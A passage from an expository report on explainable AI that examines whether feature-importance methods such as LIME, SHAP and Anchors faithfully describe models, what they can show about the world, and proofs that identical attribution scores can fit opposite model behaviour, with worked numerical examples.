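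Flagging is appropriate when the omitted features make no difference, whereas focusing is appropriate when they do make a difference but would distract. A feature missing from a LIME chart could have been left out for either reason, or because it ranked sixth and the analyst had set the limit at five. A biologist knows that real bats don't live in infinite populations, but a loan applicant has no similar way of knowing why a feature was left out.

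### Aiming at a good idealization and achieving one

Sullivan accepts that falsehood isn't the issue, but replies that Fleisher has shown only what importance methods aim for. She divides the question of whether they succeed into stages.

An analyst should begin with the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to understand why she was refused a loan needs to know if her race was the main reason. If she wants advice on getting the loan next time, she needs to know what she can change, so the advice may leave out her race. Trust, the stated purpose of LIME, is harder to define. Patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, so an explanation might win trust without conveying much about the model.

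The next element is the practice, meaning the kind of idealization involved and the reason to think it legitimate. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that importance methods follow Strevens' minimalist approach, which permits distorting only what makes no difference. The ideal is then to isolate the difference-makers, and she considers three rules for testing whether a method has done so. In her notation, $b$ is the black box, $e$ is the explaining model, $X$ is the full set of input features and $I_e$ is the set of features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

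- **Map:** $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$. The explaining model reproduces all of the black box's outputs.
- **Elimination:** $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ for every group $Y$ drawn from $I_e$. Deleting any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** $P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$. Whichever rule the analyst has chosen holds with a probability above some threshold $t$.

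Rudin's example of race shows why the map rule isn't enough. An imitation based on race could nearly satisfy that rule while ignoring age. But deleting age would change the real model's predictions, so the imitation would fail the elimination rule.

Simplifications such as the London Underground map, which straightens the tunnels, and the gas law work partly because their users know where they depart from the truth. Most people who receive an importance chart know much less about the model behind it. Sullivan also warns of "explanation hacking", in which the provider of a system uses the flexibility of these methods to show people only explanations they will find agreeable.

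### The deletion rule applied to two loans

The elimination rule is easy to try on the loan model from the start of the report, which computes a score of 300 + 4 × income − 5 × debt + 10 × years in the current job and approves anyone who scores at least 500. The formula needs a number for every feature, so "deleting" a feature has to mean replacing its value, here with the average. The averages are an income of 50 thousand, a debt of 20 thousand and 5 years in the job.

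Applicant A, the woman the bank turned down, has an income of 60, a debt of 32 and 8 years in her job. Applicant B has the same income, a debt of 18 and 6 years in the job. Suppose each receives a chart showing only the feature with the Shapley value largest in magnitude, which is debt for A (−60) and income for B (+40).

| Deleted features | A's score | A's decision | B's score | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
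| None | 460 | Refused | 510 | Approved |
| A: income; B: debt | 420 | Refused | 500 | Approved |
| Years in job | 430 | Refused | 500 | Approved |
| Both | 390 | Refused | 490 | Refused |

A's chart passes, while B's fails because her debt and her years in the job can each be left out alone but not together. Testing the omitted features one at a time would have missed this.

Whether omitting features changes the decision depends on how far the total is from the cut-off of 500 and whether those features raise or lower it, not just on the size of their scores. A's chart omits larger scores (+40 and +30) than B's (+10 and +10), but A's income and job history raised her total, so removing them only moves it further below 500. In a linear model, anyone with all the scores and the cut-off can check this by addition. When features interact, the analyst has to run the model on every group of omitted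 features, and 20 omitted features form more than a million groups.

A's chart passes the test, but income, which the elimination rule treats as "irrelevant" to her refusal, is one of the things she could change to reverse it. If she earned 70 thousand instead of 60, her score would be exactly 500 and the bank would lend to her. The test missed this because it compared her income only with the average. Woodward's condition covers every permitted value of the omitted features, so A's chart fails it too.

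### How often real explanations pass

Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experiment that captured the elimination rule, and her evidence that importance methods break it is indirect. She cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time and LIME often did worse. This result bears on the map rule. She also cites Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that hid their most important feature from LIME and SHAP. Their work proves that someone can deliberately fool these methods, but it doesn't show how often the methods go wrong on models that nobody designed to fool them.

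*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) had already reported more direct evidence, from a test of LIME and Anchors against the strict version of the rule, in which the omitted features may take any values. Anchors is related to LIME and returns a short list of conditions meant to be enough for the prediction. The paper classes an explanation as "optimistic" if some input shares all the listed feature values but gets a different prediction.

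| Dataset | LIME explanations that failed | Anchors explanations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Most of the feature lists were not enough to guarantee the prediction. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) explains that this happens because these methods explore only the neighbourhood of one input, so the same explanation can fit cases that the model puts in different classes.

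Lists of features work much better as explanations when exceptions are allowed. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced an early version of Anchors, a method that searches for lists of features that keep the prediction the same in about 95% of cases. It tests each list by fixing those features and filling in the others from real rows of the dataset. The simple rules it found covered 65% of the input space for a model of census incomes and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions, with high precision.

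These results are compatible. A list can hold in 95% of realistic cases and still have an exception somewhere, and the strict test counts a single exception as a failure even if no real person has that combination of features. Which result matters depends on what the list is for. Sullivan thinks a probabilistic rule may be appropriate for developers hunting for bugs, but not for people who want the actual reason for a decision about them. It is also hard to generalize because the results differed so much between datasets. On the lending data, for example, Anchors nearly always passed even the strict test.

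### Success in use

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, proposes judging understanding by what people can do instead of arguing over what counts as an explanation. On his account, people understand a system if they can use what they know about it successfully, for example to answer what-if questions correctly, repair the system, or game it. Observers can test these abilities, and the standard can differ between a doctor and a programmer. A simplified model then needs only to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

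In his view, importance scores fail even this lenient standard. They may show which features produced an output, but they don't show how the features depend on one another, so people can't work out what would happen in a new case. He considers such scores useful to developers but of limited use to anyone else. He prefers short decision trees and lists of rules that approximate the whole model, because a reader can follow a different branch and see the result. One of his main examples is a list of rules that Rudin helped to develop for predicting strokes. Its makers trained it on data instead of fitting it to a black box, and it performed about as well as some more opaque methods. The example therefore supports Rudin's advice to replace black boxes at least as much as it supports approximating them.

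Success also has to be defined for a particular task. Highlights that merely reveal when a system is wrong, like the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, would meet Páez's standard unless the test included questions about how the output would change.

### Agreement between methods

Sullivan suggests that if no single method meets the minimalist standard, several could be used together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Analysts would then need a rule for combining methods that disagree, and she notes that multiple explanations can confuse people.

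Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this idea into criteria. They point out that usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a black box, so a method can be checked only for its own consistency and its agreement with other methods. An individual method has to meet two conditions. For any two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, let $D$ be the difference between the cases and $E$ the difference between the method's explanations of them.

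1. If $D < s$, then $E < t$: similar cases get similar explanations.
2. If $D > S$, then $E > T$: very different cases get different explanations.

The analyst has to choose the four thresholds and a way of measuring the differences. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the requirement that different cases get different explanations, since two unlike cases may occasionally deserve the same one. Methods that pass should agree with one another if they have the same explanatory goal.

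Existing methods do poorly on these criteria. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison in which no method fully satisfied the similarity condition, and they count Rudin's husky and flute example as a failure of the difference condition.

A failure doesn't always mean that the method is at fault. For example, a model might output the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) and to $x_2$ at (1.01, 1). The explanation reverses even though the inputs are almost identical and the output is 1 both times. Yet the calculation is correct, because the model switches from outputting $x_1$ to outputting $x_2$. Shapley values avoid this failure by giving each feature half the credit at both points, but they conceal the switch.

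Schuster and Boge acknowledge that passing a robustness test doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Their study is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to determine how closely robustness correlates with correctness.

### What argument can and cannot settle

The parties disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin objects to the word "explanation" more than to the numbers, which she is willing to call summaries. Sullivan doesn't rule out that current methods can succeed, and Fleisher doesn't claim that they usually do. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, Fleisher says the right idealization depends on the particular model and audience. Sullivan and Mittelstadt's group say something similar. All of them would reject a chart whose readers don't know where it stops being accurate.

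We can't determine by argument how many importance charts are legitimate simplifications of a model. The charts for Applicants A and B came from the same bank, model and scoring method, but one passed the deletion rule and the other failed. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanation methods' outputs can contribute to scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. For a claim about a model, that means stating which features the chart treats as irrelevant, and over what range, and then changing them.

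## From a faithful account of a model to a claim about the world

Feature-importance scores describe only the model, but researchers often use them to draw conclusions about the world. If the model predicts well and the scores describe it correctly, they conclude that the top features drive the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion wouldn't follow even if the model never made a mistake and the scores were flawless.

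### Two checks and a missing premise

Their argument has four steps:

1. A reliability check, of predictions against real outcomes, gives researchers a reason to believe the model's next prediction.
2. A faithfulness check, of the explanation against the model, tells them what the model computes.
3. "Income drives repayment" is a claim about the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes and mechanisms and what would happen if something changed.
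4. Neither check takes that structure as an input. A model that works as the phenomenon works and a model that reaches the same predictions by another route can therefore pass both checks equally well.

If a wrong structure can pass both checks perfectly, passing them can't justify believing that a structure is right. More detailed explanations, such as traces of the individual computations inside a neural network, reveal more about the network than a list of scores does, but no more about the world.

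Oh and Jin illustrate the gap with three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The easiest comes from a 2021 study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, and the networks relied partly on image edges and on the markers that distinguish left from right. Saliency maps correctly showed this reliance. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. But the maps highlighted markers and diseased lung in the same way, so distinguishing the artifacts from the signs of disease required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

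Testing at new hospitals exposed the misleading markers, but it can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make identical predictions on every available image. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could distinguish the two models, but by assumption none is available. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require already knowing something about the disease or the positioning.

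In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no misleading feature. Oh and Jin point out that many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a second model could also agree on every input while working differently inside. A scientist whose model had the right structure would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because her evidence would have been equally good with the other model.

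This case is less of a problem for importance scores than the other two. Permutation importance and Shapley values depend only on the data and on inputs and outputs, so they don't describe the model's internal workings. If "every input" includes values that somebody sets by intervening, the model would also correctly predict what would happen if its features were changed, which is most of what Woodward requires of an explanation. It wouldn't show the steps in between. If "every input" covers only values that occur naturally, however, a flawless predictor can still be wrong about interventions. For example, a model that predicts storms from falling barometer readings could also predict one when somebody pushes the needle down, which doesn't cause a storm.

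One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model so that it can represent only mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe the phenomenon's structure, to the extent that the built-in knowledge covers it. But the modeller supplied that structure rather than discovering it through either check.

### How it might work and how it does work

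Oh and Jin object to a strong reading of importance scores, on which the scores reveal how the phenomenon works. They accept a weak reading, on which the scores only suggest how it might work, if something outside the model supports the suggestion. That support could be existing theory, evidence from similar systems or the possibility of an experiment. Without it, researchers can't tell a candidate cause from an accident of the training data.

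The distinction comes from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which explains it with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although no coin required more than 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. The result showed how segregation could arise without institutional racism. It didn't show why any real city was segregated until researchers found evidence, years later, that such preferences affect where people move.

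Oh (2024) had defended explanations of finished models more strongly in an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Oh starts from human experts, who often decide well but explain their decisions with a story they construct afterwards. People trust them anyway because of their record. Oh argues that explanations of models can earn trust in a similar way if researchers state the limits of an explanation and test what it suggests. In medicine, for example, researchers could use importance scores to turn a diagnostic model's computations into hypotheses about biology, then check them.

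The two papers recommend much the same practice but differ over how much credit the explanation deserves. Oh calls the cycle of interpreting and testing a legitimate source of scientific knowledge, whereas the later paper argues that the explanation supplies a candidate claim and outside evidence justifies it. The later view is more convincing, and the comparison with experts supports it. A chess player's long record of wins is a reason to trust her next move, but not her account of how she found it.

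### Missing evidence or missing explanation

Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to learning about a phenomenon from a large network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people instead blame opacity, reasoning that nobody can learn from a network if nobody can follow what it does. Sullivan supports her view by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque.

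- One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help explain why a doctor should biopsy a particular mole, at least on the white skin that dominated its training data.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did well on schizophrenia but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which its makers attributed to routine screening. Sullivan takes this to mean that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it mostly supplies hypotheses for further research.
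- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but they acknowledged that it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that it explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

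The comparison shows that opacity can't be the whole problem, since it stays roughly constant while the amount we learn varies. But it doesn't show that good evidence is enough for an explanation. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, offer AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. This Google DeepMind network predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and it learned to do so from about 170,000 known structures. Plenty of evidence links its predictions to real proteins, but they don't explain how a protein folds.

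Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, explains why evidence of this kind falls short. He imagines a scientist who has trained a network, knows that it is reliable and uses it to predict a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurs, she needs to meet five conditions:

1. She has an explanation, meaning an argument for the outcome that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and nothing irrelevant.
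2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. She accepts it.
4. She can reason with it, for instance about slightly different weather.
5. She has good grounds for accepting it.

The network supplies an argument of sorts. Its premises are today's measurements and the claim that the weather develops as the network's function describes, and its conclusion is that there will be a storm. But the second premise is just the network, whereas the premises of a conventional weather simulation include the Navier–Stokes equations, which are laws of fluid motion. The network may contain something equivalent, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does, and she can't accept, justify or reason with an explanation she doesn't have. Because she doesn't meet the first condition, she can't meet most of the others.

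In a 2023 study, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, which seems to show that a network can supply a law. Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out", arguing that the researchers had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

Beisbart is more hopeful about comparing many predictions, which is how importance methods work. One climate study trained a model on monthly global temperatures and ran it with and without the warming influence of human emissions. The model reproduced the observed rise only with that influence, which suggests that emissions are a cause. Beisbart accepts this inference if the model has the correlations right and no cause missing from the data changes along with the input. Neither condition requires knowing how the model works inside, but the second requires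 knowing a lot about the climate. Even when both hold, the comparison identifies one relevant factor but not the mechanism that connects it to the temperature.

Link uncertainty therefore covers two gaps, one in the evidence about correlations and one in the evidence about causes. We can have overwhelming evidence that a model tracks correlations accurately and still lack evidence about causes, which we would need before treating the top-ranked features in an importance chart as an explanation.

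### Testing an explanation against its rivals

The test that Boge and Mosig ask of an explanation is to find a case where it predicts one result and its rivals predict the opposite. They measure how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a result $E$ with the formula

$$\frac{P(H\mid E) - P(H\mid \text{not } E)}{P(H\mid E) + P(H\mid \text{not } E)}$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that $E$ is irrelevant to $H$.

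Boge and Mosig discuss a network that sorted images of tissue into tumorous and healthy. Maps of its activity highlighted certain regions, perhaps because they contained cancer or perhaps because they were bright. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If a chemical stain that marks cancer has a 90% chance of matching the map under the cancer hypothesis and a 10% chance under the brightness hypothesis, a match scores (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 for cancer and −0.8 for brightness. If a match were equally likely under both hypotheses, it would score 0 for each and the test could not distinguish them. When the researchers stained the tissue, the results fitted the cancer hypothesis. But as Boge and Mosig note, this established only what the network was detecting, since pathologists already knew what tumours are.

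Their best example of a claim about the world comes from pharmacology. Some drug molecules act on two biological targets instead of one, and chemists want to know why. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forest models to tell the two kinds of molecule apart, then used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered most to the predictions. In several cases these atoms formed the structure of caffeine, which suggested that a caffeine core causes a molecule to act on both targets. A literature search found a 2008 study in which different molecules, also built around caffeine, acted on the same two targets.

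Boge and Mosig say this left a causal link to caffeine as the only reasonable explanation. That claim is too strong. The models misclassified nearly all of the few single-target molecules that contained caffeine, so caffeine alone isn't enough to produce the effect. The 2008 study also provided more molecules with caffeine, but testing the hypothesis required a comparison with similar molecules that lacked it. Boge and Mosig propose such a comparison as a further test, along with altering the caffeine structure to see whether the effect disappears.

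### What a summary of a model can estimate

Statistical theory supports more modest claims about the world without a new experiment for each one. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) start with a question about the phenomenon and work out whether any summary of a model could answer it. They call a summary that can answer the question a "property descriptor".

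In their example, a researcher named Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line and finds that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She can read this off the model because the slope describes how students' grades in the two subjects are related. A neural network that uses all the available information, such as age and parents' education, reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its internal numbers means anything by itself. Laura has to analyse the network as a whole, which takes five steps.

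1. **State the question as a formula.** Laura wants the expected maths grade $Y$ of students with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$, which is $E[Y \mid X_p]$.
2. **Check that a perfect model could answer it.** The best possible model under squared error is $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, the expected maths grade given all the features $X$. Averaging it over the students who share a Portuguese grade gives exactly what Laura wants: $E[Y \mid X_p] = E[m(X) \mid X_p]$.
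3. **Apply the same calculation to the real model.** Laura averages her network's predictions instead of $m$. The result is a conditional partial dependence plot. The calculation is continuous, so a network close to the perfect model gives an answer close to the right one.
4. **Estimate the result from data.** Laura regards Portuguese grades as noisy, so she adds copies of the records with the grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. She then averages the predictions for each grade.
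5. **Measure the uncertainty.** The network isn't perfect and the data are limited, so she calculates 95% confidence bands that allow for both. They are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere, where there are few students.

The resulting curve estimates a fact about Portuguese students, with a stated margin of error. The margin depends on the untestable assumption that the learning method would find the perfect model on average over many training sets. Laura could also have skipped the network and averaged the real maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when a more direct method is more reliable. They recommend one when outcomes are scarce or hard to measure but features are easy to collect, because the model can predict the missing outcomes.

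The same approach shows which question each familiar method can answer, provided that the model is close to the best possible one:

| Question about the phenomenon | Method |
|---|---|
| What outcome should we expect if we know only this feature? | Conditional partial dependence plot |
| How much worse would our predictions be without this feature? | Conditional permutation importance, which gives the feature values that fit the other features |
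| What is the feature's fair share in predicting outcomes overall? | SAGE, which applies Shapley values to the model's error |
| What is its fair share in predicting one case? | Conditional Shapley values |

### Which association an importance score can establish

Ewald and colleagues examine in detail what importance scores can establish about associations in the world. A doctor with a model that predicts a disease from several blood measurements might want to know whether one measurement is related to the disease at all, whether it adds anything to all the others, or whether a particular few could replace it. A feature that is informative on its own may add nothing to the others, as in the bicycle example, and a feature that is uninformative on its own may be informative when combined with others. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up.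 If people leave the switches up or down at random, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on unless you also know the position of the other.

Ewald and colleagues prove that permutation importance does not, in general, show whether a feature is related to the outcome. Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, that both are unrelated to $y$, and that a model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. The prediction is always 0, so if all the variables are standardized, the average squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match with its copy and raises the error to 3, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 2 although it is unrelated to $y$.

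A score of zero can be just as misleading. If a feature affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average, the model that minimizes squared error doesn't use it, and shuffling the feature doesn't change its predictions. The feature then scores zero, even though an investor might care a great deal about it.

A score above zero does show that a feature is related to the outcome if, among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of all the others. The two switches fail this condition because, when the light is on, if one is up, the other is down. The condition is about the world, so a researcher has to defend it with knowledge of the world, however good the model is.

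SHAP charts need even more care. Ewald and colleagues point out that SHAP values come only from the model's predictions, which are never compared with actual outcomes. A model that had learned nothing true about repayment would still produce a full chart of SHAP values that sum correctly.

### Why the answer stays associational

Laura now knows how maths grades vary with Portuguese grades. A school that is considering extra Portuguese lessons wants to know whether they would improve maths. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that an ordinary predictive model can't answer this, because it represents only the patterns in the data it learned from. A small invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 students fall into four groups:

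| Portuguese | Parent with a degree | Students | Maths grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 40 | 14 |
| High | No | 10 | 10 |
| Low | Yes | 10 | 14 |
| Low | No | 40 | 10 |

Students with high Portuguese grades average 13.2 in maths and the rest average 10.8. Laura's method would correctly give a difference of 2.4 points. But if educated parents raise both grades and nothing else connects them, Portuguese lessons won't raise maths grades.

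Now suppose the numbers stay the same, but the second column is headed "Finds the maths textbook easy to read" and good Portuguese makes the textbook easy. Lessons that raise a student's Portuguese from low to high now raise the chance of reading the textbook easily from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points to the expected maths grade. The data are identical in both worlds, so the trained model and all its importance scores are too. A perfect model would predict maths from the second column alone, so permutation importance would give Portuguese a score of zero in both worlds, even though Portuguese is what the school should teach in the textbook world.

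With assumptions about causes, a faithful account of a model can support a claim about the world. To make an ordinary partial dependence plot, researchers set everyone's Portuguese grade to the same value, leave the other features alone and average the predictions. Here the average is 12 for both high and low Portuguese grades, so the plot shows an effect of zero. That is the correct causal effect if the second column records parents' education, but not if it records ease of reading. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that such a plot shows a causal effect when the other features account for the common causes of the studied feature and the outcome, and don't include consequences of the studied feature. Researchers can also train models on data from interventions, so that the models predict correctly when somebody changes the inputs. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from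 Machine Learning* that models built for causal inference can provide scientific explanations, while standard predictive models can't support the same inferences.

This is consistent with Oh and Jin's argument, which allows claims about predictive patterns in the world, such as those a property descriptor estimates. They say a claim about structure needs outside premises, and the causal assumptions are those premises. Laura's school could also get its answer without a model, by giving lessons to a random half of the students with low Portuguese grades and comparing the two groups' maths results a year later.

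## Proofs that the same scores can fit opposite behaviour

No ordinary predictive model can establish alone whether Portuguese lessons would raise maths grades. It is easier to find out what the model would output if its inputs changed, because anyone with access can change them and look. Yet correctly calculated importance scores can fail to reveal even this, and two models with two features each are enough to show why.

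Each feature is either 0 or 1. The first model outputs 1 when exactly one of the features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The second adds two separate contributions, $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,(1 - x_2)$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | "Exactly one" model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we want to explain the output at (1, 0), which is 1 in both models, against a baseline in which all four inputs are equally likely. The Shapley value needs the expected output when each group of features is known:

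| What is known | "Exactly one" model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the "exactly one" model, $x_1$ adds nothing when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, which averages to 0.25. In the additive model it adds 0.25 either way. The same holds for $x_2$, so each feature scores 0.25 in both models.

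Flipping both features changes the input to (0, 1). The first model still outputs 1, but the second outputs 0. A reader who sees two scores of +0.25 will probably guess that flipping both features lowers the output, which is true only of the second model. The scores don't show how the features interact. In the first model, what $x_1$ contributes depends entirely on whether $x_2$ is already known, and averaging over the two orders hides this.

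Someone who also saw the explanation for (0, 1) could tell the models apart, because each feature scores +0.25 there in the first model and −0.25 in the second. The usual global SHAP chart would show the same two bars of 0.25 for each model, because it averages the sizes of the local scores and ignores their signs.

### How to build a model to fit a score

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every method with two properties. The first, additivity to the total, means that the scores sum to the output minus its baseline average. The second, linearity, means that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

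If a model is a sum of functions $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \cdots$, the two properties together leave only one possible score for feature $j$:

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \text{average of } g_j \text{ over the baseline}$$

The score depends only on the function's value at one point and its average, so functions that match on both get the same score, however they behave elsewhere.

Imagine a model that predicts how much a patient will benefit from a medicine at dose levels 1 to 5, all equally common in the baseline. The patient takes dose 3, and her doctor wonders whether dose 4 would be better. Here are three models that the doctor might be using:

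| Model | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Average | Score at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Falling near 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Flat near 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The dose scores +1 in all three models, but the first predicts that dose 4 would help, the second that it would do harm, and the third that it would make no difference.

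The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the case, then adjusts the model's outputs elsewhere until the average produces any chosen score. For example, if the rising model predicted a benefit of 8 at doses 1 and 5, its average would be 5 and the score at dose 3 would be −2, but the model would still rise around dose 3.

This requires an assumption about the class of models and another about the baseline. The class must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near one case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. That is why the rejected loan applicant could rely on her scores.

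The baseline must give some weight to inputs outside the range the user is asking about. If the doctor used dose 2 alone as the baseline, the three models would score +1, −1 and 0, and she would learn how dose 3 compares with dose 2. Matching the baseline to the question therefore partly solves the problem, but the user needs a definite question before calculating the scores, and the doctor would still know nothing about dose 4.

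### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees the scores and applies a rule to decide between two claims about the model, such as "the output rises between doses 2 and 4" and "it falls". She may use any rule, including one that involves chance.

Suppose her rule outputs "rises" with probability $p$ when the score is +1. The rising model and the falling model both get that score, so the rule is right about the first with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities sum to 1 for any $p$, as they would for a coin toss that ignores the model. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

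The result covers two common uses of importance scores. Recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better outcome, requires distinguishing the rising model from the falling one. Finding spurious features requires distinguishing a model that responds to a feature from one that doesn't, like the flat model.

The theorem's guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that scores mislead half the time. A rule could be right about nearly every model ever trained and still fail on a pair like the one above. But the theorem does rule out trusting a score just because the method satisfies good axioms, since additivity to the total and linearity are two of the axioms people cite in the method's favour.

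The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient's scores don't add up to the total. If smooth curves joined the points in the table, with slopes at dose 3 that matched the trend, the gradients there would be about +1, −1 and 0, and would distinguish the models correctly. If a smooth model's gradient isn't zero, it always gives the right direction for a small enough change in the input. But how small the change must be depends on how sharply the model bends, which the gradient doesn't measure. The doctor has to choose between whole doses, and a model's output could rise just above dose 3 and fall well before dose 4.

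### Asking the model directly

The proof shows that models that fool SHAP exist, but it doesn't show whether the doctor's model is one of them. An obvious objection is that nobody would design a model to do this. However, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have already seen interpretability methods fail in many cases.

Their alternative is to define the question precisely and test it by running the model. The doctor can enter dose 4 and see whether the predicted benefit goes up. To check many possible changes, she can sample them at random and count how many raise the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 18,400 random samples are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of how many features the model has. A computer can often run that many evaluations quickly.

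Querying the model directly is better for anyone who has access to it and knows what to ask. A loan applicant usually has no access, and a scientist exploring an unfamiliar model may not know which changes to try. Importance scores appeal to both because they seem to answer many questions in advance, but the theorem shows that they can't guarantee those answers.

### When the top feature makes no difference

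A second group of proofs compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, start from one input $v$ and the model's prediction for it. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in $v$ guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take:

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

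A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. This kind of irrelevance is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, because once the features in a minimal set are fixed, changing an irrelevant feature can't alter the prediction.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) restates the argument with a small example. A model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

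With all four inputs equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when $x_1$ is known, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The feature that settles the output scores zero because its two contributions cancel, and the feature that makes no difference gets all the credit.

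A defender of Shapley values could reply that 0.25 correctly answers a different question, since inputs with $x_2 = 1$ do have a higher average output across all the inputs. But a short list drawn from these scores would contain only $x_2$, which stops mattering once $x_1$ is fixed. The list should contain $x_1$ instead.

The published version of the 2023 paper, *Explainability is Not a Game*, shows how sensitive the ranking of features can be to cases that have little to do with the person whose prediction is being explained. In its example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 0, unless they study arts, when it predicts 4 for those from non-urban homes and 7 for those from urban homes. A second version of the model changes only the 4 to 2 and the 7 to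 3. The table gives the scores for an urban honours student who studies sciences.

| Feature | Score in first model | Score in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban home | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

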